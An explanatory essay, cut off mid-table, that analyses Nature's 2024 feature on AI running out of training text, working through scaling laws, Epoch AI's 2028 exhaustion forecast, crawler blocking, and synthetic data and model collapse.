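# Nature's "The AI revolution is running out of data" and the limits to scaling

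## What the article says, and why language models need so much text

*The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* is a news feature by Nicola Jones, a freelance journalist in Pemberton, Canada. Nature published it on 12 December 2024 (volume 636, pages 290 to 292). It covers a possible shortage of text for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing, much of it from the public web, and their use of this text is growing far faster than the supply.

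The feature reports on other people's research. Jones interviewed researchers, took remarks by two prominent computer scientists from public talks, and cited six studies. One forecasts when public text will run short, and another measures how many websites block the programs that collect it. The other four cover a geometry program that learned from artificial examples, the damage that training on AI output can do, how fast training methods improve, and the value of training on the same text repeatedly.

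### The argument of the article

Jones begins with scaling, which means building larger neural networks and training them on more data. It drove much of the past decade's progress in AI. Some specialists think scaling is nearing its limits, partly because computing uses so much energy and partly because the text usually used for training is running short. For the second point, Jones relies on Pablo Villalobos, a Madrid-based researcher at the institute Epoch AI who led the forecast. Villalobos expects the typical training set to be as large as the whole stock of public online text by around 2028.

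Access to that text is also becoming more restricted. Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology leads the Data Provenance Initiative, a grass-roots group that audits AI data sets. He said publishers were blocking the crawlers that gather web pages, and he strongly suspected that the shortage was already causing problems. Several newspapers were suing OpenAI by then. If the courts required developers to pay for text, Longpre thought academics would suffer most, because they have the least money.

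Most of the article concerns workarounds. Companies could use private material, such as messages on their own platforms, or pay people to write. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had told a Bloomberg technology summit that worries about running out take too narrow a view of data, because fields such as health care hold untapped information. Villalobos was "not very hopeful" that specialised data of this kind would help language models much. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had argued in a lecture that images and video offer far more to learn from than text. Developers can also use models or programs to generate training material, known as synthetic data.

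Others hoped to get more from the text they already had. Niklas Muennighoff, a PhD student at Stanford, and his colleagues had found that training a model on the same text several times improves it. Andy Zou, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University who studies AI security, suggested that language models may already hold enough knowledge, and that the next advances would come from having them reflect on it. OpenAI's o1, then its latest model, took a similar approach by using more computation for each answer.

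Jones also suggests that the shortage could push the field away from big, all-purpose models and towards smaller, specialised ones. This is the least supported step in the argument, since none of the six studies forecasts such a shift. Many developers were building small models, but they had a good reason to do so even without a shortage, because small models are cheap to run.

The mood of the piece is calmer than its headline. "I don't think anyone is panicking at the large AI companies," Villalobos told Jones.

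### Tokens, parameters and compute

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the 2028 forecast, reports that one token corresponds to about 0.8 of a word in large samples of English. The model is a very large mathematical function, and the adjustable numbers in it are called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token of a passage. The training program then compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every parameter so that the prediction would have been slightly better. This process repeats across trillions of tokens.

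Researchers measure the work involved in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and call the total for a model its training compute. A good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

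A developer with a fixed amount of compute must therefore choose between training a large model on little text and training a smaller one on a lot. Until 2022 most developers favoured larger models. In an influential 2020 study, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times larger. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and so were much larger models.

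Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They looked for the best division of compute in three ways: tracking models of fixed size through training runs of different lengths, fixing the compute and varying the model size, and fitting a formula to all the results. With all three methods, they found that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. They traced much of the disagreement with Kaplan's group to the schedule by which adjustments to a model shrink during training. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be.

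The team then tested the prediction. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The team used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that this is only one comparison at large scale, but it was enough to change how developers trained language models.

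Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, which means splitting a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text to get the best model. The exact ratio is less certain than the principle that parameters and tokens should grow together. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, reports that several groups have confirmed the principle, while one found that better text lowers the ideal ratio.

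### How much text a given amount of compute needs

The two rules combine into a formula for the demand for text. If D = 20N, then N = D/20, and putting this into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/20. Solving for the tokens gives

D = √(20 × C / 6)

Villalobos and colleagues use this formula to estimate how much training data a model used when its developer keeps that secret. They estimate that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra each took about 5×10²⁵ FLOP to train. Multiplying that by 20 and dividing by 6 gives about 1.67×10²⁶, whose square root is about 13 trillion tokens. The corresponding model would have about 650 billion parameters.

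The amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so demand for text rises much more slowly than spending on chips. A hundred times as much compute, 5×10²⁷ FLOP, requires only ten times as much text, about 130 trillion tokens, because the model also grows tenfold. Demand still rises, though, and a stock of text that barely grows cannot keep up with it forever.

Could developers leave the text as it is and put all the new compute into larger models? Longpre told Jones that this tends to produce slow and expensive AI. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted gives a second reason. It describes the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as

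L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here E is the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. Adding parameters shrinks the middle term, and adding tokens shrinks the last term. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. If the amount of text is fixed, the last term stays the same however large the model becomes.

With the published constants, the removable part of the loss (everything except E) is about 0.127 for the 13-trillion-token model above. A hundredfold increase in compute, divided evenly between parameters and text, lowers it to 0.064. If the whole increase goes into parameters, it falls only to 0.096, and even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would only reach 0.088. These estimates apply the formula far beyond the models it was fitted to, so the exact figures aren't very reliable, but they show why developers wanted more text as well as more chips.

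### Overtraining

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 minimises the loss for a fixed training budget and leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. That cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and a company with millions of users pays it for every token the model produces. Many developers therefore overtrain, which means they build a smaller model than the rule recommends and train it on more text until it is as good as the larger model would have been.

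Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated when training a smaller model for longer reduces total compute. In one of their cases, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens for users over its lifetime. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the 13-billion-parameter model would need 5.2×10²² FLOP in use and a 7-billion-parameter model only 2.8×10²². The smaller model needs extra training to match the larger one's quality, but the developer still saves 1.7×10²² FLOP overall, or 17% of the total. The case for training a smaller model for longer gets stronger as people use the model more.

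They also trained 47 models to see whether small ones eventually stop learning. The smallest, with 150 million parameters, was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter. Larger models were still improving at the highest ratios the team had the resources to test, which went up to 1,000. Each further gain took more text, however, and constants fitted only to runs at ordinary ratios overestimated how much the extra text would help.

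Developers have moved a long way in this direction. The figures below come from Epoch AI, except those for GPT-3, which Hoffmann and colleagues list.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
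| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion active | 15.5 trillion | 484 |

Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, and these "active" parameters determine most of its running cost. Among models that anyone can download, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. As the two Llama models in the table show, the largest model in a family usually stays closer to the rule of 20, because overtraining at that size is very expensive.

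Overtraining increases the demand for text, but less than proportionally. With the same compute, raising the ratio of tokens to parameters from 20 to 100 multiplies the number of tokens by √5, or about 2.2, because the ratio is under the square root. In the example above, the number of tokens rises from 13 trillion to 29 trillion.

Newer ways of using models strengthen the incentive. A developer can have a model attempt a problem many times and keep a correct answer, if there is some way to recognise one. A model with a 10% chance on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. Small models use little enough computation to allow many attempts. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that once they counted the computation used by those attempts, the best plan was a much smaller model trained on far more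 than 20 tokens per parameter. Their models all had fewer than a billion parameters and faced fairly simple tasks, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to the largest systems.

### Three claims under one headline

After reporting the 2028 forecast, Jones writes, "In other words, AI is likely to run out of training data". That is a stronger claim than the forecast, and the headline is stronger still. Both combine three separate claims: that developers will have used all the public text, that pretraining will stop improving models, and that progress in AI will stop.

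Villalobos and colleagues forecast only that training sets will grow as large as the usable stock of public text. They say this need not hold back scaling, and they think developers will probably get past the bottleneck with other data and more efficient training.

Pretraining would stop improving models only if those remedies failed and larger models stopped helping too. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, came close to predicting this on 13 December 2024, the day after the article appeared in print. He was accepting a "Test of Time" award in Vancouver at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The award honours influential papers from ten years earlier, according to Belgrave, Fan and colleagues in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* (2024). "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," Sutskever said, as Dastin (2024) reported for Reuters. His reason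 was that computing power keeps growing while data does not, since "we have but one internet". In a transcript of the talk, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, he also calls data "the fossil fuel of AI", a comparison that others went on to repeat.

Jones's blog post *AI runs out of data* has a similar image, of an oil rig drilling through layers of books. Like oil, text formed slowly and is being drawn on quickly, but developers can train on the same text again, whereas burning oil destroys it. Sutskever added that the existing data would still take the field quite far, and he named synthetic data, AI agents and longer reasoning as things people were already trying.

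Results since the article appeared suggest that pretraining is not the only source of progress in AI, so running out of text would not by itself stop that progress. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Among models without that training, the best score has risen by 6 points a year.

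## When public human text would be used up

The 2028 date comes from comparing the amount of public text worth training on, which hardly grows, with the size of the largest training sets, which more than doubles every year. Villalobos and colleagues had to estimate both, and their estimate of the text supply is much less certain.

### How much text there is

Nobody has counted the web, so the team began by using word frequencies to estimate the size of Google's index, the collection of pages that its search engine can return. If a word appears on one in a thousand pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The team repeated this with 100 words and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. They took the result counts from Google's interface for programmers,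 which gives about twice as many results as the ordinary search page and so doubles the estimate.

The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a free archive of the web from which most open training sets derive. A token takes up about four bytes. That gives

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion, because the team ran a simulation over a range of values for each input instead of multiplying the central values. The 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. These figures are for the raw stock, which is all the text in the index before filtering.

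Much public human text is spam, boilerplate or near-duplicate pages. In one experiment the team used, the best model was trained on only a tenth of the raw text. Other filtering results supported keeping more, and the team estimated that 10% to 40% was usable. They then allowed for the gain from training on the same text repeatedly. They capped this gain at a factor of 5, although the experiments they drew on suggested that a very large number of passes could raise it to as much as 15.

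What remains is the effective stock. With values from the middle of those ranges, the sum is

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 306 trillion tokens

In its summary of the study, Epoch AI gives a rounded figure of 300 trillion tokens for the stock of public human text, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper's main chart puts the stock nearer 400 trillion, which changes the forecast by about four months.

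The effective stock counts repeated use of the same text. In this example, only about 100 trillion tokens are distinct good text, and repetition accounts for the other two thirds of the stock.

The stock also grows slowly, though the exact rate is uncertain. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, even though people keep publishing. Dead links may cancel out new pages, Google may be holding the index to a fixed size, or the method may miss growth outside the West. The team assumed growth of between 0% and 10% a year. Even at 10%, the date would move by only about half a year.

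### How fast training sets grow

For demand, the team looked at about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Dataset sizes had grown 2.4-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 3.0. The largest sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. Four more years of the same growth gives

10 trillion × 2.4⁴ ≈ 330 trillion tokens

so demand passes 306 trillion around the start of 2028.

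This trend can't continue forever because developers have limited money for chips and electricity. The team therefore made a second projection by forecasting the most training compute developers could afford each year and converting it into tokens with the compute-optimal rule. The two projections stay close until about 2030, when the compute-based one begins to slow. The published forecast weights them equally and has a median of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

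A tenfold uncertainty about the stock leaves an interval of only six years because growth is so fast. With 2.4-fold growth a year, an effective stock of 100 trillion tokens would last until the second half of 2026, and one of 1,000 trillion until 2029. Uncertainty about the growth rate matters about as much. With a stock of 306 trillion tokens, 3.0-fold growth a year brings the date forward to 2027, and 1.9-fold growth pushes it back to 2029.

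Overtraining also brings the date forward. Training at five times the compute-optimal ratio requires extra text equal to nearly a year's growth in training data, and Epoch AI projects that the stock would run out in 2027 in this case. Overtraining by a factor of 100 would take ten times the text and exhaust the stock by 2025. That would have required about 240 trillion tokens in 2025, several times more than any developer is known to have used.

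After public human text is used up, developers could still improve their models for a while by making them larger. Epoch AI calculated that, with training sets held at 300 trillion tokens, these gains would level off only after matching those from about a hundredfold increase in compute under the usual approach of scaling models and data together.

### Why the forecast moved from 2024 to 2028

This was the second forecast from largely the same team. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality language data "before 2026". Epoch AI later described that forecast as saying 2024. Both dates fit the 2022 table, which gives medians of 2024.5 from the historical trend and 2024.1 from projected compute, with 90% intervals ending in 2025. They expected low-quality text to last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

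The earlier forecast assumed that good training text was about half web pages and half curated material, such as books and scientific papers. The scarcity of curated material limited the total to about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can learn from repeated passes over the same text raised it by another factor of two to five. Together, these changes bring the estimate to between 100 trillion and 250 trillion tokens, which accounts for most of the increase to 300 trillion.

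The 2022 forecast predicted demand well. Training sets did pass 10 trillion tokens in 2024, with Meta's Llama 3 and with DBRX, which the software company Databricks trained on 12 trillion. The forecast failed because it defined usable text too narrowly. The 2028 date depends on the same kind of judgement, which is a reason to treat it with some suspicion. However, a thirtyfold increase in the estimated stock delayed the projected date by about four years, and another increase of that size would delay it by only about four more.

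Even in 2022, the researchers thought a lack of data was unlikely to significantly slow the scaling of AI by 2040, despite the dates they had projected. They put the chance at about 20%, a figure they got by polling members of their own institute.

### The whole web and private messages

The *Nature* article gives Villalobos's estimate of all the text on the internet, 3,100 trillion tokens, and then reports that supply and demand will meet around 2028. Developers would need only about 300 trillion tokens by then, roughly a tenth of that total. The article leaves out the smaller figure, so a reader could easily conclude that they will be training on all 3,100 trillion.

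For the larger number, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, scaled this to the number of internet users in earlier years, and added up the yearly totals. The result includes pages that search engines cannot reach, such as posts visible only to logged-in users, and is not filtered for quality. If developers could use all of it, growth of 2.4-fold a year would exhaust it in about six and a half years, in 2030 or 2031.

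The same arithmetic tests Villalobos's remark to Nature that ten times as much data would buy only around three years. If demand multiplies by 2.4 each year, a stock that is k times larger lasts longer by

log k ÷ log 2.4 years

For k = 10 this is 2.6 years, somewhat less than "around three". The result would be closer to three if demand slowed towards 2030, as in the second projection.

Private text would help less than that. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion) of text, and messaging apps about another quadrillion. The *Nature* article gives one quadrillion for all private content, which seems to merge the two. Adding both to a web of similar size would roughly triple the total, which would delay exhaustion by 1.25 years according to the formula above, compared with the year and a half Villalobos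 and colleagues estimate.

These numbers are very rough. For the platforms, the team estimated the text on four sites, divided each figure by that site's share of web traffic, and averaged the results, which ranged from 140 trillion tokens (Reddit) to 3,000 trillion (Facebook). The messaging estimate also contains an error. It assumes 100 billion messages a day, averaging 5.66 words, and counts each as 4.5 tokens, but at 0.8 words per token the average message would be about 7 tokens. Correcting this raises the yearly total from 165 trillion tokens to about 260 trillion, which would delay the bottleneck by only another two or three months.

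No developer could collect all this data. It belongs to rival companies, much of it is chatter with little training value, and using it would violate the privacy of people who thought they were writing to friends. Company policies also differ. When the article appeared, the video-conferencing company Zoom promised not to train AI on customers' content, while the transcription service Otter said it trained on customers' transcripts after removing identifying details.

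Paying people to write more is even less promising as a source of bulk text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is about 88 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the training set projected for 2028. Commissioned writing still makes sense for small amounts of expert material.

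### Blocked crawlers and the courts

These estimates all concern how much text exists, but some owners of that text don't want AI companies to use it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured how many. The researchers studied 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three widely used open training sets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They used the Internet Archive's saved copies of each site to track changes from January 2016 to April 2024, mainly in robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the crawlers that should not access the site.

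Among the sites that supply the most text, the share of tokens that were fully blocked rose from less than 3% to 20–33% in a single year. The article quotes this result correctly but omits the figure for the three training sets as a whole, which rose from about 1% to 5–7%. The rise began in mid-2023, just after OpenAI and Google let site owners block their AI crawlers by name. News sites had the largest increase, from 3% of their tokens to nearly 45%.

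This audit counts a token as restricted if its site blocks any one of seven organisations, so any one developer faces a smaller shortage. Among the largest sites in C4, blocks on OpenAI covered 25.9% of tokens, blocks on Anthropic 13.3% and blocks on Meta 4.1%. The file also has no legal force, and a crawler can ignore it. Terms of service, which may be easier to enforce, restricted 45% to 55% of the tokens in the three training sets, but Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore them.

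Even if every crawler obeyed the blocks, the 2028 date would change little. Losing 7% of the stock brings it forward by one month, and losing a third by less than six months. The blocks would have more effect on the kind of text that remains. A block can't remove pages that a developer has already copied, so the loss falls on new writing, especially journalism. A crawler that obeyed every block would collect fewer pages from newspapers and forums, and a larger share of its pages would come from shops and companies.

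The courts could impose a stricter limit. In the New York Times' case against OpenAI and Microsoft, all three parties asked the judge on 4 September 2026 to rule in their favour without a trial, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the judge had still not decided by early November whether the training was fair use, an exception to copyright. Any trial would probably take place in 2027.

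### Old books

Printed books are a source of text that crawler blocks don't affect, and in 2026 someone was buying them in large numbers. A Dutch rare-book dealer told Fortune (2026) about an emailed bulk request that didn't explain what the books were for. Court records from 2025, cited in the same article, revealed that Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, removed the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the books away. By December, sellers in several countries were reporting large orders for obscure titles, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026).

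Most of the buyers are unidentified, so the link to AI is usually the sellers' guess. There is better evidence in one case, where the news site 404 Media persuaded a bookseller to hide a tracking tag in an order of around 1,000 books and the tag ended up at an Amazon site used for AI training, according to a summary by the programmer Willison (2026).

Books can't supply enough text to close the gap. The average book came to about 140,000 tokens in a sample that Villalobos and colleagues used to compare ways of splitting text into tokens, so one trillion tokens would take about 7 million books. Demand is projected to rise by 34 trillion tokens between 2025 and 2026, which would take some 240 million books to cover. The attraction of books must be the quality of their text and the fact that much of it has never been online.

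### What developers have disclosed since 2024

The demand projection is two years old and can now be checked against some real training sets. The table compares the simple 2.4-fold trend with totals that developers of open models have published. The Llama 4 Scout figure comes from Meta's documentation for the model, and the Qwen3 figure comes from Alibaba's technical report. Trinity Large is a 2026 model from the American company Arcee.

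| Year | Projected size (trillion tokens) | Disclosed training totals (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | Llama 3: 15 |
| 2025 | 24 | Llama 4 Scout: about 40; Qwen3: 36; Kimi K2: 15.5 |
| 2026 | 58 | Trinity Large: 17 |
| 2027 | 138 | |
| 2028 | 332 | |

The published totals for the largest training sets of 2025 are well ahead of the forecast, but they include more than human writing. Meta trained Llama 4 on images and video as well as text, and Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of the tokens for Qwen3. A published total may also count the same text more than once, whereas the forecast is for distinct tokens. These sets therefore contain less human text than the totals in the table, but nobody outside the companies knows how much less.

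For 2026, by contrast, Trinity Large fell short of the projection, using less than a third of the 58 trillion tokens. However, Arcee is a small company, and nobody would expect it to have the largest training dataset. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the developers most likely to have reached 58 trillion tokens, but they disclose little about the training data of their leading models, so public information can't show whether any of them did.

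A modest shortfall in the size of training sets would not delay exhaustion for long. If the largest set of human text in 2026 held 40 trillion tokens and continued to grow 2.4-fold a year, developers would still reach the effective stock in 2028. If it held 17 trillion, they would reach it in 2029. A lasting slowdown in growth would cause a longer delay. At 1.5-fold a year from 40 trillion tokens, developers would reach the effective stock in about 2031.

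## Other kinds of data: specialised, visual and synthetic

Scientific instruments and cameras record far more data each year than people write, and language models can already produce trillions of words of text. Whether any of this can replace human writing in training depends more on what a model can learn from it than on how much there is.

### Specialised data

According to Nature, Fei-Fei Li cited health care, the environment and education as sources of untapped information. Astronomy and genomics produce several million terabytes of compressed data a year, according to an estimate that Villalobos and colleagues use. At face value, that is about 10¹⁸ tokens, roughly a thousand times their estimates for text, images or video.

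Converting the data into tokens makes it look more useful than it is, because much of it is noise or repetition. Any two people's genomes, for example, are about 99.9% identical. And the data would help a language model only if training on it made the model better at language. Researchers use the term transfer learning for cases where training on one kind of data or task improves performance on another. Programming code can make up for part of a shortfall in ordinary text, and Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which mixing text and other kinds of data in equal amounts improved performance on both. It is not yet known whether star surveys or DNA sequences would help in the same way.

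Villalobos seems to have become more doubtful about transfer learning during 2024. The study he led calls it a promising way past the bottleneck, but by December he had told Nature that he had little hope for it. Li's argument doesn't depend on whether transfer learning works, because she was talking about AI in general. A model trained on medical scans can become very good at reading scans without getting any better at English. Specialised data could therefore drive a lot of progress in medicine and science without easing the shortage of text for language models.

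### Images and video

Yann LeCun argues for visual data by comparing a language model with a small child. A modern language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at roughly 270 words a minute for eight hours a day. LeCun calculated that a four-year-old has already taken in 50 times as much data just by looking at things.

LeCun was comparing raw volumes of data, and the result depends entirely on that choice. A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has had about 16,000 waking hours by the age of four, or 58 million seconds. For the child to come out 50 times ahead, each second of sight has to count for as much as 9 million tokens of text. Villalobos and colleagues use a rate of 30. They took a low estimate of about three tokens' worth of information per image and the hundreds of tokens that image-processing models often use, and chose a value in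 the middle. They then treated a second of video as one image. At that rate the child has seen

58 million × 30 ≈ 1.7 billion tokens

and the language model has read nearly 6,000 times as much as the child has seen.

Neither unit measures learning. Counting raw data gives full weight to every second spent looking at the same wall, while counting text-equivalent tokens may miss what people rarely write down, such as how a cup tips over. LeCun thinks language models lack this kind of knowledge, and he told his audience that training on language alone would never produce human-level AI. The factor of 50 is weak evidence for that claim, though the claim may be right.

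The team also used the rate of 30 to estimate how much visual data exists: 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video. The image figure corresponds to a trillion photographs a year for ten years, and it counts photographs taken, many of which never reach the public web. For video, the team took the 500 hours that people upload to YouTube every minute, scaled that up to ten years, and divided by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic.

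The video figure appears to contain a mistake. Five hundred hours a minute is about 0.95 trillion seconds a year, and at 30 tokens a second the same steps give about 4,000 trillion tokens. The published figure matches a rate of 10 tokens a second. Adding the published image and video stocks to the 510 trillion tokens of indexed text multiplies the total by 4.2, which would delay running out of data by about 1.6 years if demand grows 2.4-fold a year. The corrected figure multiplies the total by 9.5 and extends the delay to 2.6 years. Both results generously assume that a token of video is as useful to a language model as a token of text.

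Video is easy to make. If all 7 billion image sensors manufactured in 2020 had recorded for a year, they would have produced around a thousand times the existing stock of video, though most of the footage would have shown little of interest.

### Synthetic data and the value of checking

"Synthetic data" covers several practices with different risks. A developer can generate problems whose answers a program can check, have a model rephrase human text, or have a model write new text without a source text.

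The article's example of checkable data comes from AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that learned to solve geometry problems from 100 million artificial examples, with no human demonstrations. The researchers generated random diagrams, used a deduction program to work out what followed from each, and turned the results into proofs. The rules of geometry guaranteed that the proofs were correct. Chess programs that learn by playing themselves have a similar advantage, because the rules determine who has won.

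Checking matters because a model's output depends only on its parameters, its prompt and some random numbers. Unless the prompt contains something new, a second model trained on that output can't learn anything about the world that the first hadn't already learned. A checker adds information from outside. Suppose a model solves a type of problem on 20% of its attempts. Training on all the attempts would teach the next model to succeed about 20% of the time. If a program discards the failures, every remaining example is correct. Because only one attempt in five passes, learning that an attempt passed provides log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information.

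The benefit depends on the checker's accuracy. If 20 of every 100 attempts are right, and the checker passes all of those plus 5% of the wrong ones, it keeps 20 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so a sixth of the new training set is wrong.

Synthetic computer code can also be tested by running it. In his lecture slides *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Tramel (2026), a researcher at the chip company NVIDIA, gives the example of a model translating a short Python function into C++. Running both versions shows whether they agree. Ordinary prose has no equivalent test, and Villalobos and colleagues thought it unclear whether the success of synthetic data in mathematics and games would extend to prose.

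The article cites OpenAI's 2024 statement that its models were generating 100 billion words a day. That is 36.5 trillion words a year, or about 46 trillion tokens, three times the training set of Llama 3. But most of those words are unchecked answers, many of them to similar questions. Generating text is also very cheap. Tramel estimates that a small model running on 2024 chips can produce a billion tokens for $14 to $35, so matching the 300 trillion tokens in the effective stock of human text would cost about $4 million to $11 million. If volume were enough, developers would already have solved the data shortage. What users type to OpenAI's models may be more valuable than the answers, because their questions and corrections come from outside the model.

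### Model collapse

Copying unchecked output can also do harm if it continues over several generations of models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the result model collapse. In its simplest form it goes like this:

1. A model learns from human text and then generates a new body of text.
2. By chance, some rare facts, words and styles don't appear in the new text.
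3. The next model trains only on that text, so it has no way of learning what is missing.
4. It generates the training text for its successor, and more rare material disappears.

Suppose a fact appears in one sentence out of 10,000, and each model trains on 10,000 sentences from the previous one. The chance that the fact is missing from the first batch is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training text perfectly, the chance that the fact has vanished rises to 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. A fact that appears in one sentence out of 100 will almost certainly survive all ten, which is why collapse begins with rare things. Shumailov and colleagues prove that in this idealised setting the process eventually ends with a model that can produce only one output. Real models add further errors, because they can't represent every pattern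 and their training is imperfect.

The team tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, used it to generate an artificial data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

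The article relied on an earlier study of image generators, *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), first posted in 2023. The paper named the decline of models trained on synthetic data Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. Nature describes the paper's best-known result as faces with strange hash markings, generated by a model trained "in part" on synthetic data. The most striking of these faces came from a harsher test, in which every model after the first was trained only on synthetic images. When the original photographs stayed in the training set, the marks were fainter and the decline was slower, but it still happened. Adding enough new photographs in every generation prevented the decline, and modest amounts of synthetic data could then even help.

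Alemohammad and colleagues also found that selecting the best-looking images doesn't solve the problem. It can preserve quality, but variety disappears faster.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues reported a more optimistic result. They pointed out that in most earlier experiments, researchers discarded the old data in each generation, whereas text on the web accumulates. They trained series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Errors grew with every generation when each new batch of stories replaced the last, but stayed level or fell when each batch was added to all the earlier data. Performance still declined when the training set grew at the same rate but contained only synthetic stories, so the larger size alone did not explain the difference.

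They also proved a version of this for linear models, which are much simpler than language models. If new data replace old data, every round adds about the same amount of error, so the total after n rounds is proportional to n. If data accumulate, the batch added in round i is only 1/i of the whole, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to about 1/i². The sum

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

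never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds there are. After 100 rounds, replacement has added 100 units of error and accumulation about 1.6.

So "avoiding" collapse here means that the error has a limit, though synthetic data can still do damage. The results for images are less encouraging. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a face generator, errors kept rising slowly even with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared. That fits what Alemohammad and colleagues saw when they kept their original photographs. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), a later paper on image generators, reports that no method had yet completely prevented decline in a closed loop without outside knowledge. However, developers of language models are not in a closed loop and have little reason to throw away human text.

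### Rephrased and invented text

Rephrasing existing text is more common than training on generation after generation of raw model output, which few developers do. Tramel gives the example of rewording a statement that California generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar power. The new version adds no knowledge about California, but it may help a model learn these facts by stating them more clearly or in a form closer to the questions people ask.

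*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest systematic test of this. The researchers trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, using different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. For some mixtures, a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. For others, it wrote textbook chapters from keywords alone. The researchers then measured how well each model predicted a varied collection of human text.

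| Share of synthetic text | Rephrased web pages | Invented textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No better than web pages alone | Clearly worse than web pages alone |
| 67% | Similar to the one-third mixture on large data sets | Worse than web pages alone |
| 33% | Same loss reached 5 to 10 times faster on large data sets | Better than web pages alone after about 20 billion tokens |

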